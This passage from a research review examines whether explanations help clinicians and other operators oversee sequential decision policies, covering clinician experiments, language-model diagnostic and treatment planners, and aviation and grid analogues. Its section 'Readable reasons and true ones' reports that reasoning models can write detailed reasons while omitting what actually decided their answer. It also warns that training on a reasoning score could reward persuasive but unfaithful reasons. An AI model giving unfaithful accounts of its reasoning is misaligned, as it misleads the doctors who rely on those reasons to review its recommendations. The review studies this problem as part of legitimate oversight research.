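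The rules of thumb came closest to giving a reason that clinicians could check and dispute. When the advice was wrong, scores were highest with the rules of thumb but still below those of unaided clinicians, and the differences between explanations could be due to chance. Clinicians' confidence barely changed, from 3.67 out of 5 without advice to 3.62 with wrong advice, so they seem not to have noticed that they were doing worse.

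The researchers told clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model. This kept them from forming an opinion of a single system during the experiment, which could have biased the comparison. But on a hospital ward, doctors would see the same policy every day and could learn where it tends to go wrong.

### Explanations that few people opened

Clinicians don't always read the explanations they are offered. *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) tested a system that advises whether a patient can switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. Forty-two clinicians from 23 British hospitals each decided on 12 cases, some with the usual information alone and some with the AI's advice as well. When an explanation was available, they used it only 9 per cent of the time.

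Most decisions were similar with and without the system, and clinicians were able to identify and ignore incorrect advice. Where the system made a clear difference, it led them to keep the patient on intravenous treatment, the more cautious choice. In interviews, clinicians were enthusiastic about AI on the condition that it was supported by evidence and easy to use. The study concludes that explanations will probably play only a minor role at the bedside. The same research group's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (CAMO-Net, 2025) suggests that clinicians care more about speed, clarity and trust.

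This is good evidence that clinicians rarely read optional explanations, but it doesn't show how reading one affects their decisions. If half of the 504 decisions came with AI advice, clinicians used an explanation only about 23 times, which is too few to tell whether explanations helped. A low rate of use could be sensible if clinicians opened explanations mainly when the advice surprised them. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often clinicians open explanations for correct and incorrect advice.

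### The wider evidence from medicine

Other medical studies have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, each with at least 30 participants. Thirteen of them measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

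The studies disagree partly because clinicians responded differently to wrong advice. In three studies, explanations made them more likely to accept it. In two others, explanations of wrong advice lowered their trust. Jackson and colleagues argue that, instead of trying to increase trust in general, researchers should aim for "appropriate trust", meaning that clinicians rely on advice only when it is trustworthy.

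Thirty-six of the 45 studies were about diagnosis and only three were about prescribing, so the review provides less evidence about treatment policies than its size suggests. Explanations may well be more useful in diagnosis, because a doctor can often check them directly. If an AI marks the part of an X-ray that suggests a tumour, a radiologist can look at that part. But if an AI lists lactate and heart rate as its reasons for recommending more fluid, a doctor can confirm both readings and still not know whether fluid is the right treatment.

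Only two of the studies took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed how clinicians used AI over time. In that study, clinicians' adherence to guidelines kept rising during two weeks with the system. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that last less than an hour, since clinicians' first reactions to a system may change.

### What a test of a plan would look like

In all the experiments on sepsis, depression and antibiotics, clinicians made one decision about each patient, or revised it once after seeing the advice, and never found out how the patient responded. They therefore couldn't see a patient fail to improve after fluids and then decide whether to trust the next recommendation. Festor and colleagues considered several decisions per patient more realistic but avoided them because the number of possible situations grows so fast with each decision. Three choices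 at each of four decisions give 81 possible courses of treatment, and few physicians would follow the same one.

An experiment could get round this by comparing two plans that begin in the same way. Suppose both recommend 500 millilitres of fluid now for a patient with sepsis. If the patient's blood pressure is still low in an hour, the good plan switches to a vasopressor, while the bad plan keeps giving fluid even if the patient starts to struggle for breath. Because the first recommendation and the list of features behind it are the same in both plans, clinicians could identify the bad plan only from an explanation that includes the later steps.

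Researchers could randomly assign doctors to see the current dose alone, the dose with a list of features, or the dose with the planned next steps and the reasons for them. A fourth group could receive a text of the same length with no useful content, like the placebo that Jacobs and colleagues used, to show whether doctors respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence. Every simulated patient would respond to the fluid according to a script, so all the doctors would face the same second decision.

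Explanations of a plan would have helped if the doctors who saw them rejected the bad plan more often than the other groups did, preferably before the patient got worse, and followed the good plan at least as often. If they instead followed both plans more often or rejected both more often, the explanations would only have persuaded them or made them suspicious.

Such an experiment would have to be larger than the Imperial simulation, which had 76 decisions about bad advice in total. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the rejection of bad advice from 83 to 93 per cent, researchers would need about 160 such decisions in each group, even if every decision were independent. Using less obvious errors would help, because doctors would have more room to improve.

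A search for experiments of this kind from 2025 and 2026 found none, although several studies include some elements of one. *CLARITY* (2025) describes a system for patients with brain tumours that draws the course of treatment it expects, with the alternatives at each stage. Two medical experts compared its recommendations with the treatments that 40 patients had received, without knowing which was which. They judged the system's choice better in 35 per cent of cases and no worse in another 60 per cent. This comparison tested the quality of the system's choices, but not whether seeing the drawn course helps a doctor spot a bad one.

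Other researchers have studied sequences of decisions in games. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) helped players by limiting their options, without explaining a plan. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested whether explanations helped people work out why an agent in a game had failed. It randomly assigned 70 people without AI expertise to receive explanations or none. Understanding a failure afterwards is a different task from recognising a bad plan in time to stop it.

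The closest recent experiment with doctors varied the form of the advice rather than the explanation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) asked 228 intensive-care physicians to treat difficult cases with the help of an AI whose advice was often poor. Those shown a single recommended treatment chose one of the options experts rated best 56.3 per cent of the time, although always following the recommendation would have achieved only 31.8 per cent. They often improved on poor advice by choosing a treatment one step away from it. Physicians without advice chose a top-rated option 47.1 per cent of the time, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

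Physicians in that experiment could also choose a conditional plan, such as giving less than a litre of fluid and starting a vasopressor if the patient did not respond. The AI could not recommend such a plan because it ranked only treatments for the next four hours. Nobody seems to have tested explanations of plans, perhaps partly because of technical limits. Perera and colleagues note that common feature-ranking methods capture the long-term reasons for an action poorly, and that few methods for summarising a whole course of decisions work well on noisy clinical records.

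### The wrong tool or the wrong explanations?

These results could mean that explanations are the wrong tool for catching bad advice. The explanations in the Imperial simulation went beyond lists of features to include predicted risks of death and similar past patients, but there was no sign that these protected anyone from bad advice. Expert rules of thumb didn't protect the clinicians in Jacobs and colleagues' study either. In the antibiotic study, clinicians mostly didn't look at the explanations. If so, hospitals should put their effort into trials, fixed dose limits and quick access to a senior colleague instead.

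A computed policy is most valuable when it recommends something better than what doctors already do. An accurate explanation of that recommendation may look implausible to doctors, because it rests on patterns they have not seen. Nagendran and colleagues describe this as a paradox for designers. If doctors judge explanations by whether they fit existing beliefs, they will reject some of the policy's improvements along with its mistakes.

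Researchers may instead have tested the wrong explanations. The list in the first Imperial experiment described how typical the patient was, not why the dose was right. In the simulation, the explanations did not change when the advice became dangerous. No experiment tested an explanation of what the policy would do next, which is often the reason for its current recommendation.

Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues found some support for this view when they interviewed 25 physicians. One of their displays listed the features that made a patient typical of similar cases, much as the first Imperial explanation did, and the researchers saw no sign that this influenced anyone. The same display also listed unusual features, which did change how physicians reasoned. For one patient, it flagged a history of heart-valve disease, which can make fluid risky. Four of the five physicians who saw this checked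 other signs of how well her heart was working, decided the problem had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six who saw her case without AI gave her more than a litre. Nobody knows whether giving more fluid was better, but the information did lead physicians to examine her data more closely.

The evidence better supports the first reading when a single dose is displayed with a list of features. A developer should not count such a list as a safeguard against bad advice, and a regulator should not accept it as evidence that doctors can oversee a system. The experiments don't justify extending that conclusion to explanations of a plan. We can reasonably expect these to help when a later step is dangerous, since a doctor can't object to a step that nobody has mentioned. But lists of features once seemed reasonable too, and doctors in a hurry may be no more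 willing to read a plan than a list.

The experiments also do not show whether interpretable policies help, because they tested only explanations added to advice. In the simulation and the antidepressant study, the researchers made up the advice instead of taking it from a policy. None of the participants learned a short decision tree and then had to notice when its recommendation did not suit a patient.

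## What changes when a language model makes the sequence of decisions?

The explanations in those experiments were short additions to a recommended dose or drug. A language model can write several sentences of reasons at every step, in words a doctor would use, but these reasons are not guaranteed to describe how the model reached its decision. Developers have begun to use such models as clinical policies that ask questions, order tests and recommend treatments.

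### The conversation as the state

The AI Clinician reduces each patient to one of 750 states. A language model can instead use the whole conversation so far, including every question it has asked and every answer. If $h_k$ is the transcript at step $k$, the model draws its next action from a probability distribution, and the reply $o_{k+1}$ extends the transcript:

$$a_k\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_k),\qquad h_{k+1}=(h_k,a_k,o_{k+1}).$$

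Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which usually number in the billions. The action is text that other software interprets as a question, a test order or a final recommendation. Because the model usually samples its text, the same transcript can lead to different actions on different runs.

This means the designer doesn't have to choose in advance which parts of the past to keep. But there are far too many possible transcripts to list each one with its action, so a hospital can't print the policy as it could print a table or a decision tree.

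### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

Microsoft's MAI-DxO chooses questions and tests until it reaches a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and a test based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system requests it. If the system orders a test that the patient never had, the gatekeeper generates a fictional result that fits the case, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong choice. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

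Within MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors:

- one keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities
- one picks up to three tests that would best separate them
- one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis
- one objects to expensive tests that would add little
- one checks the others' work for errors and inconsistencies

*Science* published newer results for MAI-DxO in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system diagnosed 83 per cent of the difficult cases correctly. Physicians diagnosed 36 per cent correctly with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would usually send the hardest cases to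 specialists. The cases were also simulations, so the scores don't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (字母榜, 2026) retells one case from the *Science* paper. A patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO linked the symptoms to the patient's stomach bypass and low-fruit diet, identified scurvy as a possible cause, and ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed it. A doctor could follow this reasoning and check it against the test result.

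The panel's debate may not fully explain how the system finds a diagnosis, since a model can sometimes do nearly as well without it. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6 per cent without the panel, at an estimated cost of $7,850 per case, and 79.9 per cent with it, at $2,397. The five roles therefore saved a lot of money but barely changed o3's accuracy, although they raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that improvements in the underlying models also contributed much to the newer results.

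The probabilities need similar caution. INTERPOLE calculates beliefs with a fixed formula and derives each action from them. MAI-DxO instructs the model to update its probabilities after each finding, but the model writes these numbers as text. They may not follow from the evidence, and the choice of the next test may not depend on them.

### A planner for colon cancer

In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose a patient's first treatment. They used the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, and kept 142 of them for the final test. The model starts with a one-line summary and has up to five turns. In each turn it writes its reasoning, then either requests facts from the record or recommends a treatment, which ends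 the case.

Another language model, GPT-5.2, then scores the attempt from 0 to 5 on information gathering, treatment choice and reasoning. It compares the attempt with the treatment and reasons in the oncologist's notes. The reward is

$$r=\frac{r_{\text{information}}+r_{\text{treatment}}+r_{\text{reasoning}}}{15}-0.2\,p-0.4\,c,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the planner made a formatting error and $c$ is 1 if it ran out of turns without recommending anything. During training, the planner made eight attempts at each case, and the algorithm made the text of the better attempts more likely.

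Adding the scores together can hide which parts of an attempt went well. An attempt that scores 5, 1 and 3 has the same total, 9, as one that scores 2, 4 and 3, although the second chose a much better treatment. The training method that worked best for this planner therefore compared the eight attempts on each score separately before combining the results.

Training raised the planner's average reward from 0.34 to 0.61, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.51 as a planner. About two-thirds of the trained planner's lead over GPT-5.2 comes from the penalty for unfinished cases, because GPT-5.2 ran out of turns in 17 per cent of its attempts and the trained planner in 1 per cent. The trained planner scored higher than GPT-5.2 on treatment (3.45 against 2.70) but lower on reasoning (2.79 against 3.02). A model can therefore match oncologists' treatments more closely while giving reasons that match theirs less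 well. However, GPT-5.2 also extracted the oncologists' reasons from the notes and did all the scoring, which may have favoured its own style of reasoning.

Four oncologists tried 34 of the test cases under the same rules. They averaged 2.91 for treatment, compared with 3.38 for the planner. Each score measures agreement with the treatment that a particular oncologist chose, so the planner's higher score doesn't show that it makes better decisions. The four oncologists' low average suggests that several treatments were often defensible.

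The two systems leave different records for a reader to inspect.

| | MAI-DxO | Colon cancer planner |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Questions and tests, then a diagnosis | Requests for facts, then a first treatment |
| Steps to follow | Each question, test, result and estimated cost | Each request, the part of the record that came back, and the treatment |
| Written reasons | Likely diagnoses, objections and arguments about tests | A passage of reasoning at each turn |
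| Benchmark for the answer | The published diagnosis | The treatment in the oncologist's notes |

The planner's search tool always returns the closest match, even when the record lacks the requested fact. If the planner requests a genetic test that is missing from the record, it can receive a different result and may then base its treatment on that. A reviewer can find this mistake in the planner's log by comparing the request with the reply.

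Neither system has yet managed a patient over time. The colon planner makes only the first treatment decision, and no clinical time passes while it gathers facts. MAI-DxO's test cases had already ended, so its choices could not make the patient better or worse. Both tasks are therefore much simpler than sepsis treatment.

### Readable reasons and true ones

A stated reason is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. A medically sound reason can still be unfaithful, because the model may have chosen the treatment for a different reason. A faithful reason is useful even when it is medically wrong, because a doctor can then object to the model's real reason.

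Researchers test faithfulness by changing one fact and seeing whether the answer changes as the stated reasons imply. If $h$ is the original transcript and $h'$ is the same transcript with one fact changed, the effect on action $a$ is

$$\Delta=\pi_\theta(a\mid h)-\pi_\theta(a\mid h').$$

Suppose a planner recommends immunotherapy and cites as the reason a defect in the tumour's DNA repair, which makes such drugs more likely to work. A tester changes the record to show normal DNA repair and runs the planner 20 times on each version of the record. If the number of runs that recommend immunotherapy falls from 18 to 2, $\Delta$ is 0.8 and the stated reason is probably faithful. If it falls only from 18 to 17, the defect had little to do with the choice. The tester also has to change facts that the planner did not mention. If changing the patient's insurance cuts the recommendations from 18 to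 9, the planner has left out an important reason.

The test can mislead if the record contains the same fact twice, since the planner may still use the copy that the tester did not change. In a sequence, changing an early fact may also lead the planner to ask different questions. The tester can keep the rest of the transcript fixed to measure the direct effect on the final answer, or let the planner start again to measure the effect on the whole sequence.

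In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Katie Matton and colleagues ran tests of this kind on medical exam questions and found cases in which models' explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. The same year, researchers at Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, for which they added hints about the answer to general multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse, but the results show that a model can write out detailed reasoning and omit what decided its answer.

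The colon planner's reasoning score is higher when the planner's reasons fit the facts it has gathered and resemble the oncologist's. The score doesn't measure faithfulness. Chen and colleagues did not change facts in the record to see whether the recommendations changed accordingly. Training on such a score could teach a model to write convincing reasons for treatments it would have recommended anyway.

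Under the American rule, a doctor must be able to review the basis for a recommendation. A developer could supply a clear explanation with every recommendation, but if the explanation doesn't reflect how the model reached the recommendation, the doctor isn't reviewing its basis.

### Do written explanations improve diagnosis?

Two large experiments have tested how model-written explanations affect people's diagnoses. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or to see one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4. Each radiologist was given 20 cases with scans. The table shows how much more often each GPT-4 group was right than the radiologists who worked alone.

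| What the radiologist saw | How often GPT-4 was right | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step reasoning did best, beating the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points. But GPT-4 also got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, so the 7.2 points combine the effect of the explanation with the effect of more accurate advice. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for differences in the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage over the plain diagnosis was no longer statistically significant. The result is encouraging, but it supports step-by-step answers as a whole more than it supports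 the explanations in them.

The second experiment included people without medical training. Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles (*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 2025 preprint; published in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026). Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong about two of them. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, while others also saw reasons written by GPT-4V.

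The written reasons made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with the reasons and 8.6 without. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the reasons and 14.6 without. Because the AI was right five times out of six, the reasons still raised average accuracy. But if an error caused by wrong advice did four times as much harm as a correct answer did good, showing the prediction alone would have been slightly better.

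A separate image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons to support them. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V cited the mole's uneven shape, a textbook sign of melanoma. GPT-4V could not have reported its own reasons for the prediction, yet the public found its text persuasive. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

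Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on the harder task of naming the skin disease. Wrong predictions barely affected their accuracy, but they were right only 11.5 per cent of the time without help, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The paper describes them as resilient. Medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence that training helps. Written reasons did not improve physicians' accuracy more than the prediction alone did, but they did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

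The order in which physicians saw the AI's output and gave their own answer also seemed to matter. When they saw the AI's prediction and written reasons first, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. A hospital could reduce this dependence on the AI by asking physicians to record their own view first.

Like the earlier experiments on doses and drugs, both of these tested single decisions, in this case diagnoses with a known answer.

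### What written reasons can't tell people

Written reasons are best suited to explaining why a policy recommends this step now. They are most useful when someone can check them soon afterwards, as with the vitamin C test.

A language model can also write a plan for the patient in plain language, including what will happen if the first treatment fails. Many of the cancer patients in the interviews wanted this. But the plan doesn't bind the model, which generates a new recommendation from a longer transcript at the next visit. That recommendation may differ from the plan even if the patient has responded as expected. Developers could save each plan and measure how often later recommendations follow it.

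Written reasons are little help in judging whether the system treats the same patient consistently. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times on every test case. GPT-5.2's average reward was 0.51, or 0.65 counting only the best of the three runs for each patient. The trained planner's figures were closer, at 0.61 and 0.67. The two figures would have been equal if all three runs for each patient had earned the same reward. A doctor who sees only one run, with clear reasons, can't tell that another run might have led to a different treatment.

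The reasons a language model gives for its decisions about one patient also do not show what the system would do for others. A committee can read a short decision tree and check that it never treats a sicker patient less intensively. To check this for a language model, the committee would have to run the system on many pairs of patients who differ only in how sick they are. If it found no violations in 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, and the result would apply only to patients like those in the test. The committee would also have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the underlying model.

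A hospital could avoid some of these problems by using a language model to gather information and a short, approved decision tree to choose the treatment. Staff could then check the model's questions against the patient's answers and test results, and read the tree.

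## Do other high-stakes settings need the same kind of understanding?

Aviation regulators have approved ACAS X, a family of systems that tell pilots how to avoid a collision, although its policy is a table of numbers too large for anyone to read. A hospital that insists on a short decision tree is asking for more interpretability than those regulators did. Operators of electricity grids have begun to use software that recommends switching actions, and they have more time than pilots do to examine its advice.

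### How ACAS X chooses and revises its advice

The older collision-avoidance system, TCAS, follows hand-written if-then rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that ACAS X instead uses an MDP. In the version that gives vertical advice, a state consists of the difference in altitude between two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are too close horizontally, and the previous advice. The actions are commands such as "climb" or "level off", or no command. The transition probabilities allow for random movements by the other aircraft and for a varying delay before the pilot responds.

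The model behind ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, assigns a large cost to a collision and a smaller one to issuing, strengthening or reversing a command. Designers work backwards from the last moment, as in the Bellman equation, and store the expected cost $C(s,a)$ of every action in every state. Gross was worried to find that a sepsis policy relied heavily on previous doses, but ACAS X deliberately includes the previous advice because reversing a command can confuse a pilot.

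Sensors don't show exactly where the other aircraft is, so the system gives each possible state a probability $b(s)$ and picks the action with the lowest expected cost:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\sum_s b(s)\,C(s,a).$$

Suppose the other aircraft is slightly above with a probability of 0.7 and slightly below with a probability of 0.3. Descending carries a penalty of 5 if it is above and 60 if it is below, climbing carries the reverse, and waiting carries a penalty of 20 either way. The expected penalties are 21.5 for descending, 43.5 for climbing and 20 for waiting, so the system gives no command. A second later, new readings raise the probability that the aircraft is above to 0.9, and the penalty for waiting has risen to 25. The expected penalty for descending is now 10.5, so the system gives the command to descend.

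The collision avoidance system receives new measurements about once a second, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from Europe's air-traffic organisation. It usually issues its first command 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, according to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, a draft circular from the American aviation regulator. With 25 seconds left, the system can reassess its advice about 25 times, more than the AI Clinician does in 72 hours. It may strengthen "climb" to "increase climb", reverse it to "descend NOW", or weaken it to "level off" once the aircraft are far enough apart. The sequence ends with the message "clear of conflict".

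### What pilots have to predict

Pilots have no time to review the basis for a collision-avoidance command, and they are not required to. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires them to follow the command immediately, even if an air-traffic controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

A collision over Überlingen in Germany in 2002 shows why partial compliance is dangerous. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller, who didn't know this, told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. Both aircraft descended, and 71 people died. Following a TCAS command is safe only if the other crew doesn't do the opposite of what TCAS told them, much as the first dose in a treatment policy may be right only if the next shift follows the plan. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk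 of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and both crews respond.

Pilots therefore need to know exactly what each command requires. An earlier version of TCAS used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly. EUROCONTROL cites a study that found 15 cases in French airspace in 2004 and 2005 in which pilots did the opposite. The next version replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". The meaning of this command is obvious, but levelling off is sometimes a stronger response than the situation needs. This small drawback of interpretability comes from simplifying the actions instead of the rule that selects them.

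Pilots also have to know when the system will not give a command. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington. The NTSB, the American transport safety board, found that the jet's crew had heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* explains that TCAS did not follow this with a command because the jet was too low. The crew had to find the other aircraft and decide what to do themselves. In a presentation on the accident, the NTSB (2026) concluded that callouts giving the other aircraft's direction, height and distance could help pilots find it faster. Such details are most useful when the system leaves the decision to the pilot.

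### Why certifiers rely on tests and proofs

Experts can read TCAS's rules but still have trouble foreseeing their effects. Katz and colleagues report that even a small change can affect collision risk in ways that are hard to predict, so each change needs extensive analysis. One flaw in version 7.0 was discovered only after airlines had started using it. If two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically while both climbed or descended, the system failed to reverse its command. This happened at Überlingen, and EUROCONTROL counts eight more cases in European airspace over the next five years. Version 7.1 added a reversal for this situation, but only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first command and at least four seconds remain, so that the pilot has time to respond.

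Simulation helps certifiers better predict what a policy will do. Researchers used nine months of American radar data to model how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. They can then simulate as many encounters as they need and count how often the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. If this happens once in a billion encounters, a reliable estimate requires billions of simulations. Importance sampling reduces that number by generating dangerous encounters more often and correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

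Off-policy evaluation in medicine uses the same mathematics, but researchers can't generate more patients whose treatment matches the target policy. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* describes simulations in which ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, had about 20 per cent fewer near-collisions than TCAS 7.1 and gave fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals.

The simulator can still be wrong, so the developers of ACAS Xa also flew 279 scripted encounters and then tested the system for nine months in ordinary American airspace. The flights exposed problems that the developers had to fix. Aircraft that use the approved system broadcast every command it issues, and regulators and researchers collect these broadcasts to look for faults.

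Random simulations can miss rare failures, so researchers also use formal proof. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues determined for which positions and movements of two aircraft ACAS X's advice is safe, under precise assumptions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends this approach to encounters in which the other aircraft also manoeuvres. Such a proof covers every encounter that meets its assumptions, but no others.

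### Compressing the table into neural networks

The table for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, takes up more than two gigabytes, which is too much for some aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) approximated such a table with neural networks that need about a thousandth of the storage. The networks also improved safety and efficiency in simulations. The best-known version has 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous command (five options) and the time until the aircraft are too close vertically (nine ranges).

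These networks became a standard test for software that proves facts about neural networks, starting with *Reluplex* (2017). A typical question is whether a network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are flying level and the other aircraft is below. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes 186 such problems and allows 116 seconds for each. Reluplex took between seconds and days, and never finished some of them.

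However, proofs of this kind cover one command at a time, and whether two aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of commands and movements. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined the full sequence by working backwards from possible collisions, and found that the compressed system could fail to prevent them. This is consistent with Julian's simulations, because a policy can be safer on average and still fail in rare encounters. Such networks can also be safe. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had already verified the safety of two simplified systems.

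The unsafe networks copied an early prototype, not the table that regulators later approved for airliners. Researchers are still looking for a way to certify networks like these, for example in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). A hospital would face the same problem if it proved that every dose a sepsis policy could recommend was within safe limits, because it still wouldn't know whether a whole course of those doses was safe.

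### Switching actions in a grid control room

Grid operators try to prevent congestion, which occurs when a line has to carry more power than it safely can. An overloaded line can set off a chain of failures that ends in a blackout. Operators can often relieve congestion by changing the connections at substations so that power takes a different route.

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, uses a program called GridOptions to suggest such changes up to 24 hours ahead. The program shows evidence for and against several options, and the operators make every decision and carry it out themselves. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight of its users and recorded three of them working freely. These three first looked at the forecast for the unchanged grid to find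 the hours and lines with too much load. They then picked a suggested strategy and checked the forecast load on each line under it. They opened a drawing of the switches involved only after that, and sometimes skipped this step because they already knew which switches to use.

The operators therefore judged each option by its predicted consequences and never looked up how the program had found it. All eight completed the test tasks, some with help, and their average trust score was 69 out of 100. The usability score of 92 is weaker evidence because it comes from the three operators in the recordings, two of whom the researchers had picked for doing well in the first test. The test also included no poor suggestions, so it can't show whether operators would notice one.

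The time available changes what operators need. After two sessions in which TenneT operators thought aloud, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, proposed a different kind of help for each of three situations:

- **An unexpected failure now:** The operator tells the program which region to concentrate on and gets workable options in less than five minutes, then chooses one plan.
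- **Congestion later today:** The operator and the program build a plan in stages, with further actions ready if the forecast changes. The program warns the operator when the plan is no longer adequate.
- **Possible congestion tomorrow:** The operator compares plans for different weather forecasts and checks whether a plan made for one would also work under another.

These are design proposals, and nobody has yet shown that they lead to better decisions. But the plan for later today closely resembles what sepsis doctors wanted, which was a next action for each likely response and a time to reassess. Grid operators can also check such a plan before acting, whereas doctors have no comparable way to test a litre of fluid before giving it. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) describes how operators explore solutions by hand and then test their decision in a simulator.

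### Matching the understanding to the setting

Medicine includes both urgent and slow decisions, so the table compares the two other settings with sepsis treatment and with a yearly review of blood-pressure drugs.

| | Collision avoidance | Grid congestion | Sepsis | Yearly blood-pressure review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds | Minutes to a day | Minutes to hours | Days or weeks |
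| Simulator | Good for aircraft movements, less certain for pilots | Good for power flows, less certain for weather | Poor | Fair for populations, poor for one patient |
| Who bears the harm | Everyone on board, including the pilots | Customers who lose power | The patient | The patient |
| Are they owed reasons? | Not for each manoeuvre, but after an accident | Not for each switch, but after a blackout | Yes, though the patient may be too ill to hear them | Yes, before choosing a drug |
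| How often people see the outcome | Separation every time, collisions almost never | Line loads every time, major blackouts rarely | Survival every time, the effect of one dose almost never | Blood pressure often, a prevented stroke never |

Proof and simulation suit collision avoidance because pilots don't have time to review the advice, and designers can define failure exactly and simulate it well. Sepsis doctors may have almost as little time, but they have no good simulator, so it would be a mistake to copy aviation's rule that people must obey the system. Designers can prove facts about a sepsis policy itself, such as that it never exceeds a maximum dose, but they need a trial to find out whether patients do better.

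ACAS X supports the argument that people can safely use a policy they can't read. If a sepsis policy had succeeded in large trials and hospitals monitored every recommendation, I think the case for demanding a readable rule would be much weaker. Doctors would still need a way to overrule the policy after examining the patient.

A forecast of consequences is most useful when people have time to compare options and good reason to trust the simulator. In medicine, diabetes probably comes closest to meeting these conditions, since the FDA has accepted a blood sugar simulator. A chart of a sepsis patient's predicted blood pressure could repeat the policy's errors and still look as convincing as a forecast of the load on a power line.

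A readable rule matters more when the simulator is poor, because an expert who reads the rule may notice a fault that the evaluation missed, such as giving minimal treatment to the sickest patients. People also need a readable rule when they must apply it without a computer or debate it in public, as with ventilator triage. Reading alone is not a sufficient check, however, since experts had access to the rules of TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system, and still missed a dangerous flaw.

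People need a reason for a particular decision when they have a real choice to make. An aircraft passenger can't choose whether the plane climbs or descends, and an explanation during the manoeuvre would be useless. A patient choosing between two blood-pressure drugs can weigh the side effects and the plan if the first drug fails, so the explanation should include that plan.

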